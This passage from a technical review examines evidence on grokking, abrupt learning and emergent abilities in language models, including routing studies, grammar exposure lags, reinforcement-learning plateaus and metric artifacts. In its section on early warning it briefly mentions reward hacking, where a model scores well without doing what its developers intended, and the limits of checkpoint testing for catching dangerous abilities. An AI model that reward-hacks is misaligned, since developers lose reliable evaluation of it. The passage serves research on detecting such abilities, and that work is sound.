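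Lv and colleagues treat the flat loss as a sign that the model had fitted its training data, but the loss can flatten while the model still predicts much of the text badly. They concede that the training loss doesn't fully capture saturation, and add a second measure, the token-loss difference, which settled after about 1.85 billion tokens. They infer that the model had by then finished learning to copy within its training text, but this measure is too coarse to rule out later improvements in copying. Even if copying in ordinary text had stopped improving, long random strings are a harder test and not a held-out sample of the same task. The late improvement on those strings therefore looks more like delayed robustness in image networks than like grokking.

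Models trained with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 per processor all learned to copy after about 38,000 updates, although by then the model with the largest batch size had trained on four times as many tokens as the one with the smallest. The training loss depended instead on the number of tokens, so two models with similar losses could differ greatly in how well they copied.

Lv and colleagues compare this constant number of updates with Wang and colleagues' finding that dataset size doesn't affect the speed of grokking. The comparison is loose because Wang and colleagues measured time in passes over the data, and a larger dataset needs more updates per pass. Raising the learning rate made copying appear earlier, and so did attention dropout, which randomly switches off some attention connections during training. These effects would be unsurprising for any ability that takes a lot of optimisation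 to learn, whether or not the model memorises anything first.

### Settled losses in a 7-billion-parameter model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, make the most ambitious claim, that grokking occurs in a practical language model but at different times for different data. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open *mixture-of-experts* model with 7 billion parameters. Each of its layers contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token.

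The team took 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions in each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They count a text x as memorised from step t* if, at every later checkpoint t up to the last one, T,

loss(x, t) ≤ ε and |loss(x, t) − loss(x, T)| ≤ δ

They grouped the texts by t*, and the test questions by the step after which the model consistently answered them correctly. They then paired groups of texts with groups of questions on similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they plot, test accuracy rises well after the training loss has settled, and the delay is longer for texts whose loss settled later. Scores on mathematics and code began to rise only after the loss had settled on many more texts than in the other two areas.

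A settled loss is poor evidence of memorisation. The team set ε separately for each area so that 20 to 25 per cent of texts would qualify before the last checkpoint. In one robustness check, ε ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 1.5, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 22 per cent, and at 2.0, 14 per cent. A model that had stored a text would give most of the text's tokens a probability close to 100 per cent.

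The order of events raises a deeper problem. OLMoE saw most texts about once, so its loss on a text could settle before it trained on that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that earlier work might count such a low loss as generalisation. It should count, because the model is predicting text it has not yet seen. The delay would then be between two kinds of generalisation, predicting text and answering questions about its subject.

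The selection of texts and questions also produces much of the pattern. The condition on δ guarantees a flat loss after t*, and choosing questions that the model ends up answering correctly guarantees a rise in accuracy. Only the order of the two is left open, and the team concentrated on texts whose loss settled early, which makes a delay more likely. Pairing the groups at random would be a useful control. If random pairs showed similar delays, the delays would not be evidence of a link between particular training texts and particular abilities.

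Before testing each checkpoint, the team fine-tuned it for three passes over instruction data, because the raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. This limits the intervention, but a late rise in accuracy could still mean that later checkpoints learn more from the fine-tuning.

The changes in routing are better supported than the delay. For each text, Li and colleagues listed the experts that carried 70 per cent of the routing weight in each layer, and called this list the text's *pathway*. They compared pathways by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. For example, if one text uses experts 3, 5 and 9 in successive layers and another uses 3, 5 and 7, the distance is 1. Pathways started out nearly identical, diverged, and then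 became more alike after the loss had settled. The early layers converged most, while the last layer became more varied.

A second measure, *pathway consistency*, compares the routing of a single text in neighbouring layers. Li and colleagues report that it rises with test accuracy. However, their printed formula gives lower values for smoother routing, so either the formula or the description has the sign reversed.

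Across the four areas, the correlation between edit distance and test accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98. Training loss was a much worse indicator of accuracy, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.79. These figures come from at most ten checkpoints, all taken after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Almost any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate strongly, so the figures don't show that routing explains the improvement.

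Two checks make the routing result more credible. Pathways for mathematics and code did not converge, so the model wasn't just routing everything more uniformly. The team also trained a 55-million-parameter model on about 25 billion tokens and tested it without fine-tuning. Its routing changed in the same way and again tracked accuracy, but this experiment did not test for a delay between memorising and generalising. The team's mathematical argument that simpler routing helps generalisation assumes a fixed router, so it doesn't cover one that is still being trained.

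### Grammar with and without exposure

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise Li and colleagues for fine-tuning the checkpoints and for having no validation split. They built a substitute for a validation split from the training text. They tested on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". The model should give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

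From each pair, they extracted the shortest phrases that contain the contrast, here "Paula references" and "Paula reference". A pair counts as *exposed* if either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and as *unexposed* otherwise. The lag is the number of steps between the exposed pairs reaching 80 per cent accuracy and the unexposed pairs reaching it. The standard definition of the grokking delay has the same form, but compares examples inside and outside the training set.

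The main model had 60 million parameters and trained for 2,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps and three seeds. Of BLiMP's 67 datasets, the team set aside those that the model learned too early or too late, those without a suitable phrase and those with fewer than 100 exposed pairs. Six remained:

| Grammatical contrast | Exposed and unexposed pairs | Lag in steps, by seed | Significant seeds |
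|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set | 873 and 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 883 and 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set | 383 and 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 476 and 524 | 300, 900, not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 234 and 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is soon to be" and similar | 254 and 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

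To test whether the lag was significant, the researchers randomly reassigned the pairs 1,000 times, without changing the size of either group, and counted how often the lag was at least as long as the observed one. This rules out group size as the explanation, but not a difference in difficulty. Phrases that occur in the training text tend to contain more common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase.

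The definition of exposure makes memorisation an even less likely explanation. A pair counts as exposed even when only the ungrammatical phrase occurs, as "student perform" does in "Did the student perform?", which would hardly help a model that relied on memory. A phrase also counts if it first occurs near step 2,000, long after the exposed group has passed 80 per cent accuracy. The team could address both problems by training one model with chosen phrases removed from its text and another with them left in, then comparing accuracy on the same pairs.

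The lag also depends on the threshold. For irregular past participles, in the one seed with detailed figures, accuracy on unexposed pairs reached 70 per cent at step 500, 80 per cent at step 800 and 85 per cent at step 1,400. It improved gradually, without the long plateau of a typical grokking curve. Training loss was still falling quickly, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, so the model was far from fitting its data.

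Models with 35 and 130 million parameters generally showed the same order. The smaller one usually reached 80 per cent on unexposed pairs first. Muckatira and colleagues suggest this may be because limited capacity forces it to find general patterns earlier, but the larger model was also trained at half the learning rate, which could be a simpler explanation.

In the 60-million-parameter model, a few heads came to attend much more strongly from the word that differs to the word that determines its form. In one head, attention from the noun to its determiner rose by 0.81 out of a possible 1. The comparison starts at step 100, when the model had learned very little, so it covers nearly everything the model learned about the contrast, not just what it learned during the lag. The team did not ablate these heads.

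Their method is still the most promising for pretraining, because it measures the same ability on exposed and unexposed examples without fine-tuning. The results so far show that small models learn some grammatical contrasts sooner for phrases that occur in their training text. They do not show a period in which a model has memorised the exposed examples but fails on the others.

### Long stretches without reward

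After pretraining, developers often train language models with reinforcement learning. The model generates several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. During this stage, researchers have found plateaus and jumps in performance that look much more dramatic than any in the pretraining studies.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote a new programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

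The model made no progress when trained with a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. The training method, GRPO, compares the rewards of several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all of them are zero. The team therefore started by rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed, and after about 100 steps returned to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of programs passed every test. Then the rate rose sharply, and the final model solved all of the held-out puzzles.

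Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but it is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of abrupt learning, because the training reward itself plateaued. During the plateau, the model was failing on the puzzles it was training on, so generalisation could not have been lagging behind a fit to the training data.

"Delayed discovery of a first success" describes only the run without the warm-up. After it, the model probably succeeded now and then long before the jump. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, that would give about three successes every four steps. The difficulty is that rare successes produce a weak signal. Suppose a single number θ controls the chance of success:

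p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) and dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

The gradient of the expected reward grows about 250-fold, from about 0.001 when p is 0.1 per cent to 0.25 when p is 50 per cent. (GRPO rescales the rewards, which changes these numbers, but there are still few successes to learn from when p is low.) Smooth reinforcement can therefore look like a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement.

Sun and colleagues' efforts to shorten the plateau fit this explanation. When they saved the model's successful attempts and reused them on the same puzzles, the jump came earlier, but training took longer to converge. Showing the model which tests its program had failed also made the jump come earlier, but made training less stable. The model may still have found a decisive strategy at the end of the plateau, as they believe. They could check by searching the earlier successes for the same strategy.

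The warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and no program passed them all. Training on easier puzzles first could replace the warm-up, depending on the puzzles. Practice on matching colour patterns led to near-complete success on the original family, which also requires finding patterns, while about equally difficult puzzles that treat colours as binary digits did not.

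Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory of when such plateaus occur. They analyse a one-layer transformer that can already perform each step of a problem and has to learn to apply the steps in order, with a reward only for the right final answer. If each step succeeds with probability q, a problem with L steps succeeds with a probability of roughly

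q^L

If q is 0.8, the chance of success is 33 per cent for five steps, 11 per cent for ten and 0.013 per cent for forty. Practice on five-step problems raises q and so makes ten-step problems learnable, which helps with slightly longer ones. If the training set jumps from five steps to forty, the model gets almost no signal from the longer problems until q is very high.

The theory predicts steady progress when difficulty increases in small steps, and plateaus followed by jumps when it increases in large ones. Huang and colleagues found this pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. With a smooth range of lengths, the models progressed steadily from shorter to longer numbers. With only a few widely spaced lengths, accuracy on the longer numbers either stayed near zero for a long time before jumping or never improved. They call the jumps "grokking-type", but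 their explanation requires no memorisation.

Sun and colleagues tested generalisation separately, on programs that simulate balls bouncing in moving containers. When they trained a model on the simplest versions, its success rate on the training problems again jumped, this time to 70 per cent at around step 200. The trained model then solved 50 to 75 per cent of slightly harder problems but under 10 per cent of hard ones. It also solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as perfectly periodic bouncing. To look for grokking here, researchers would have to keep training after the reward levels off and see whether success on those problems rises later.

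## Whether capabilities appear suddenly, and why

Grokking and the formation of induction heads both produce jumps in performance, and people often generalise from them to language models as a whole. The argument has three steps:

1. A capability depends on a circuit.
2. Such circuits form within short windows of training.
3. Capabilities therefore appear suddenly, even while the average loss falls smoothly.

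A capability can appear suddenly during training, when a model gains it between two nearby checkpoints, or across model sizes, when a trained model has it but a somewhat smaller trained model lacks it. The circuit argument is about change during training, but the best-known evidence for sudden capabilities compares finished models of different sizes.

### Jumps between models of different sizes

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. One example is short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion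 parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), refers to a list of 137 such abilities.

The size at which an ability appears varies between models. With 62 billion parameters, PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) had stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes to the architecture may explain this. A kind of model that fails at one size may also succeed at a larger one. GPT-3 could not beat chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance on the test at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

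### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact match = p¹⁰

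| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.98 removes less than one wrong token from the average answer, but it raises the exact-match score more than going from 0.70 to 0.90 does. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, the model gets one answer in 1,024 completely right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

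To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

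Multiple-choice tests require a different argument, because the answer is a single choice. Suppose a question has four options, and the probability of the right one rises from 0.22 to 0.28 while the other three share the rest equally. The model's answer changes from wrong to right. Its Brier score, the sum of squared differences between its probabilities and those of a perfect answer, improves only from 0.81 to 0.69. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used Brier scores instead.

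The metric explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole benchmark. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so it jumps only if many answers change at about the same model size, and the metric alone does not explain why they would.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92 per cent of the abilities labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, were measured by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That figure would be more informative if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results use these two metrics.

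Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They warned that exact match can hide gradual progress, and found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise, and they pointed out that classification tasks show jumps too.

A jump in exact-match accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model itself changed abruptly. The jump can still matter in practice, since a ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Testing for an abrupt change in the model requires a measure that gives credit for partial progress.

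### Jumps on continuous measures

Some jumps still appear on such measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This is good evidence of a threshold in the loss, but not necessarily of a sudden change over the course of training. The loss falls more slowly as training continues, so a small range of losses can cover a large part of a run.

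A continuous measure can also exaggerate a change. If a model is choosing between two tokens and the right one's logit goes from 4 below its rival's to 4 above it in equal steps of 2, its probability goes through

0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88, 0.98

About three quarters of the rise happens in the middle two steps, although the logits change at a constant rate. An S-shaped probability curve alone therefore does not show that a change was sudden. One also has to know how much training the steep part took.

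### Attention patterns that appear between two checkpoints

Baherwani and colleagues measured this in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. They gave the models four tasks:

- repeating a string of tokens
- completing a word that had occurred earlier in the prompt
- continuing a numbered list
- picking the right one of two names to finish a sentence

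Each task had one prompt, and a model counted as succeeding at the first checkpoint where the right token was its most likely prediction. The right token's probability stayed very low before that point, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never succeeded. Larger models succeeded earlier on average.

Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The rise took under 1 per cent of the run, though it could have been gradual within that interval.

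To find out what had changed, the team patched attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, one head at a time, without changing any weights. They ranked the heads by how much each patch raised the probability of the correct token, then patched as many as 16 of the top heads together.

With enough heads patched, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. In the string task, one of these heads had gone from spreading its attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token, and another had learned to attend to the token to be copied. In the sentence with two names, a head that had attended mainly to "John" switched to "Mary", the right answer.

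So the earlier checkpoint could already use the relevant tokens once its heads attended to them. This is much better evidence for a link between circuit and ability than two curves that rise together. However, the team chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, which makes a large effect more likely. As a partial check, they compared the top 16 heads for different prompts of the string task in the 410-million-parameter models. The sets overlapped by 23 per cent on average, against about 5 per cent expected by chance, though in one seed the overlap was barely above chance.

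Baherwani and colleagues recount a similar case involving grammar, in which Chen and colleagues observed abrupt learning in BERT, a masked language model, when particular attention heads learned syntactic structure. Suppressing such a pattern delays the grammatical ability. This finding complements the patching results, which test what separates two nearby checkpoints, by testing whether the pattern matters for learning.

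Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to study why attention patterns take so long to appear. The task with 16 output bits produced long plateaus and sudden drops in loss. When they biased the attention heads towards the right input bits, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

They found the same with cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Longer rows made the plateau longer, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the push, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length. This suggests that the delay came mostly from learning which cells to attend to, since computing the answer from the right cells was comparatively easy.

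These results support the circuit argument for simple abilities that depend on attention, in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Other abilities may be limited by the facts a model has stored in its MLPs, and patching attention patterns probably would not supply those facts.

### Gradual circuits and shared work

Other circuits form gradually. The modular addition circuit grew for thousands of steps before producing a sudden jump in held-out accuracy. Function-vector heads kept strengthening until the end of Pythia's training, and few-shot accuracy also rose gradually. A capability can therefore depend on a circuit without appearing suddenly.

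A capability can also depend on many heads rather than on one circuit that switches on. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, patching more heads generally recovered more of the performance. These heads may not all develop at the same time.

How suddenly a capability appears depends even more on how broadly it is defined. Baherwani and colleagues tested single prompts because the same model began to succeed on different prompts of one task at different times. They suggest that a model may learn how to carry out an algorithm separately from learning when to apply it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, and the model jumps from failure to success on each at a different time, spread evenly between steps 20,000 and 60,000. Accuracy on the benchmark then rises in a nearly straight line over those 40,000 steps. Similarly, a model may suddenly learn to complete one particular string while its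 string copying in general improves gradually.

### Many small jumps in a smooth average

The same reasoning explains how gains could be sudden while the training loss falls smoothly. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that language models learn many separate skills, or *quanta*. In their account, a model learns each skill abruptly, but there are so many skills that the total loss falls smoothly. One of the quanta they identified in Pythia was continuing a numbered list, and Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that Pythia models learn this abruptly.

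A toy sum shows how this works. Suppose that a model learns skills in order of how often they are needed, and that skill k is needed for a share of tokens equal to

p_k = 0.608 / k²

The constant makes the shares add up to one. A token adds 1 to the loss if the model lacks the skill it needs, and nothing otherwise. After the model has learned n skills, the average loss is the sum of all p_k with k greater than n:

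| Skills learned | Average loss | Drop from learning one more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.0000006 |

Learning the 101st skill takes the loss on its own tokens from 1 to 0 in a single step, but lowers the average loss by only 0.00006. Learning ten times as many skills cuts the average loss to about a tenth. This relationship is a power law, the kind of smooth curve researchers usually find when they plot loss against model size.

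Only the most common skills visibly change the average loss. Induction heads may have produced a bump in Olsson and colleagues' loss curves because a model can use copying in almost any text. Later skills may appear just as suddenly without visibly changing the average.

However, a smooth average does not show that these hidden jumps exist, because skills that all improved gradually would also produce one. Evidence for the jumps has to come from measuring individual abilities, as in the Pythia experiments.

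### Chance differences between training runs

Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, so chance differences between training runs can look like an effect of size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed on the 40-digit numbers and one that did well.

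These invented figures show what this does to a scaling curve, if a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed one scores zero:

| Model size | Chance of success | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The most common score jumps from 0 to 90 per cent between the second model size and the third, although the chance of success rises only from 40 to 60 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models. On a similar counting task, with the same data and settings, scores jumped sharply with model size for one seed and rose in a nearly straight line for another.

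The addition task also had a real threshold. When the team varied depth, no two-layer model succeeded, but some three-layer models did. When they varied width, the smallest models to succeed had two attention heads per layer. In both cases, models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded, so a study with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, which is a continuous metric, so exact-match scoring did not create the groups. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument does not explain this result, because a smoother metric should have removed the gap between the groups.

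Training large models from many seeds would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5 models. They made 80 copies with different random weights in the final attention layer and output matrix, and continued training each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10 per cent, they split into two groups, and with more than 20 per cent, all 80 scored about 25 per cent or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that score reliably with only 10 per cent. The copies' losses on MMLU also split into two groups, while their training losses were distributed smoothly around a single peak.

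Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the copies near zero must have been failing to give a valid answer. The split therefore mostly reflected whether a copy had learned the multiple-choice format, and it provides little evidence about whether knowledge also arrives suddenly. All the copies also shared the same pretrained lower layers, so they varied less than models trained from scratch would.

In a third experiment, failed runs had learned a different rule. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the grammatical rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn that can sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Can my unicorn that sing does move?" On such sentences, most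 six-layer models consistently followed the grammatical rule and some consistently followed the other, while the three-layer models were mostly inconsistent, with scores around 70 per cent.

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the higher success rates of larger models to their learning attention patterns faster. If so, some failed runs would have succeeded with more training. That is plausible for Pythia, where every run stops at the same step. It is less plausible for the question task, where the failed runs had settled on another rule that also fit their training examples.

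### Why small models miss rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer a reason why size affects some abilities more than others. Their theory concerns a simple network that learns several linear regression tasks at once and has room for only N features. Each feature has a *utility*:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature within the task

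They prove that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility. For example, suppose a common task makes up 95 per cent of the data and a rare one 5 per cent, and each task's features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the main feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network therefore needs room for five features to learn anything about the rare task. If the rare task made up 12 per cent of the data, the network would need room for only three.

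This produces a threshold in network size that is not an artifact of the metric. It also implies that training the small network on more of the same data would not help, because learning the rare task depends on the task's share of the data.

The small network does learn from rare examples, but before the next one arrives, common tasks overwrite what it learned. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. A larger network has already learned most of what the common tasks require, so those tasks produce only weak updates. To test this, the team withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wider networks retained enough for their learning to accumulate across batches.

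They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, and inserted examples of two invented tasks into the text. One task was to compare two of 100 arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition with arbitrary tokens for the numbers. Each task had 5,000 training examples and 5,000 held-out ones. The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

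Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies, as the theory predicts. They also did better on held-out examples, so they had not just memorised more. The paper reports grokking on modular addition only in larger models that saw the task often. At the highest frequency, each training example would have occurred about 10,000 times over a full run, which is much closer to the original grokking experiments than to ordinary pretraining.

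The language models also showed signs of the update-and-forget loop. When examples of the comparison task came in rare large batches instead of frequent small ones, the models learned it less well, even though the total was the same. Larger models kept more of the improvement between batches. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text were almost perpendicular to the direction that would improve the task, so they barely disturbed what the model had learned about it. In the 20-million-parameter model, the overlap between the two directions was erratic.

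Huang and colleagues say these results support the theory but do not fully explain scaling. They did not test models trained for an unusually long time, so the claim that small language models would miss rare tasks even with unlimited data rests on the theory and on extrapolated scaling laws. If the theory is right, raising a task's share of the training data could sometimes be a cheaper way to teach it to a small model than enlarging the model.

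### Why size affects the timing of some abilities

Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquired abilities earlier, but Aoyama and colleagues found no detectable effect of model size on when induction heads form. These findings appear to conflict partly because Aoyama and colleagues recorded when attention scores began to rise, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the model first answered a particular prompt correctly.

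The second event can come much later. Completing a repeated word, the closest of the four Pythia tasks to simple induction, came early even in small models. Repeating a whole string took longer. In a separate experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps, and none could repeat the string by the end. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads begin to form after about 390 steps with the same batch size and context length. Baherwani and colleagues think the models may have failed because their training text differed from Pythia's, but the gap between 390 and 5,000 steps suggests that having induction heads is not enough for this task.

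Frequency may explain the rest. Repeated names and phrases are common in ordinary text, so copying should have high utility in Huang and colleagues' sense, and models of every size would learn it early. Numbered lists and sentences that require choosing between two names are less common, so a small model would be more likely to overwrite what it learns from them.

The number of attention heads could also matter. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so more heads make a discovery more likely. If each head had a 1 per cent chance of finding the pattern in some period, the chance that at least one did would be 8 per cent with 8 heads and 72 per cent with 128. Adding heads consistently lowered the final loss on their artificial tasks, which fits this idea. But extra heads should help less when training pushes every head towards the right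 pattern from the start. Gibson and colleagues found such a push for induction heads in their artificial sequences, which could make when these heads form nearly independent of size.

This reconciliation is an inference from separate experiments, and none of these teams tested it. A test could use models of several sizes to repeat Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on the amount of repetition in the training text. If frequency is the explanation, model size should affect the timing little when repetition is common, and more as it becomes rare.

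## Whether a coming capability can be detected before it appears

Developers test models during training partly to catch dangerous abilities early. If an ability can develop quickly during training, a model may show no sign of it at one checkpoint and have it at the next. Barez and colleagues conclude that testing the behaviour of intermediate checkpoints offers limited assurance about the final model. Olsson and colleagues had similarly warned in 2022 that dangerous behaviour could emerge abruptly. One of their examples was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

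Changes inside a model sometimes come before changes in its behaviour, which could give developers some warning. In masked language models, a syntactic attention pattern formed before grammatical accuracy improved. Barez and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues, in which attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge improved rapidly. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew which ability they were studying.

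### Explaining, detecting and forecasting

"Early warning" can refer to three different tasks:

- *Explaining a jump* means working out, after training, what changed inside the model.
- *Detecting hidden progress* means noticing during training that an ability is developing while test scores are still flat.
- *Forecasting an unidentified ability* means predicting that a model will gain an ability nobody has yet named or tested for.

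A measure built from a known circuit can help researchers explain and detect a capability. After training, researchers used restricted loss to explain the jump in modular addition, and they could use the version of excluded loss that tests every frequency to detect the same circuit during a new run. They can even use the batch size and context length to estimate in advance when induction heads will form.

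None of this helps with an ability whose circuit is unknown. If no model has yet had a particular dangerous ability, researchers have no finished circuit from which to derive a measure, so they have looked for signals that don't depend on knowing the circuit.

### Progress behind a flat loss curve

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task in which a partly correct solution seems to do no better than chance. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and the product of a wrong triple is uncorrelated with the label, even if two of its bits are right.

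Many kinds of network nevertheless learned the task, usually after a long plateau and a sudden drop in error. They saw fresh examples at every step, so this was abrupt learning rather than grokking. (With small, reused training sets, the team observed grokking too.)

Two results suggest that the networks weren't searching at random until they got lucky. With a random search, some runs should have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The time a network took also depended mainly on its initial weights, and runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples finished at similar times.

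The mathematics shows how training can make progress without an obvious improvement in performance. Take five bits, with a label y equal to the product of the first two, and a single neuron whose five weights all start at 1. The neuron outputs the weighted sum of the bits if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the loss is minus the label times the output. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the gradient for weight i is

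−E[y · x_i · 1(sum > 0)]

where 1(sum > 0) is 1 when the bits add up to more than zero, and 0 otherwise. With a step size of η, the first update raises the two relevant weights by 0.1875η each and lowers the three irrelevant ones by 0.0625η each. A single neuron of this kind can't compute the label, but its first update already separates the bits that matter from those that don't.

Barak and colleagues call this difference a *Fourier gap*. It shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2) as the string length n grows, so small batches give only a noisy indication of the right bits. Training has to amplify this signal over many steps.

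The team also tracked a measure that doesn't require knowing the relevant bits:

weight movement at step t = largest value of |w_i(t) − w_i(0)|

This measure showed gradual progress during the plateau and distinguished networks that were learning the task from networks trained on noise, so it can detect hidden progress without a known circuit. Unlike the parity network, which had only one thing to learn, a language model learns many things at once, so its weights would keep moving whether or not a dangerous ability was developing.

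### Measuring how tightly the data fix the weights

Another approach examines the loss around a checkpoint. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so some changes to a network barely affect its loss. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures how much of this freedom the network has. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. If w* is the current solution, then for small ε,

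volume of nearby weights with loss within ε of the loss at w* ∝ ε^λ

The volume of weights with a loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ for small ε, leaving out a possible logarithmic factor. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The weights with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight is free to vary, and the allowed weights form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. In general, λ is half the number of weights if the data fix all of them, and lower if some directions are free.

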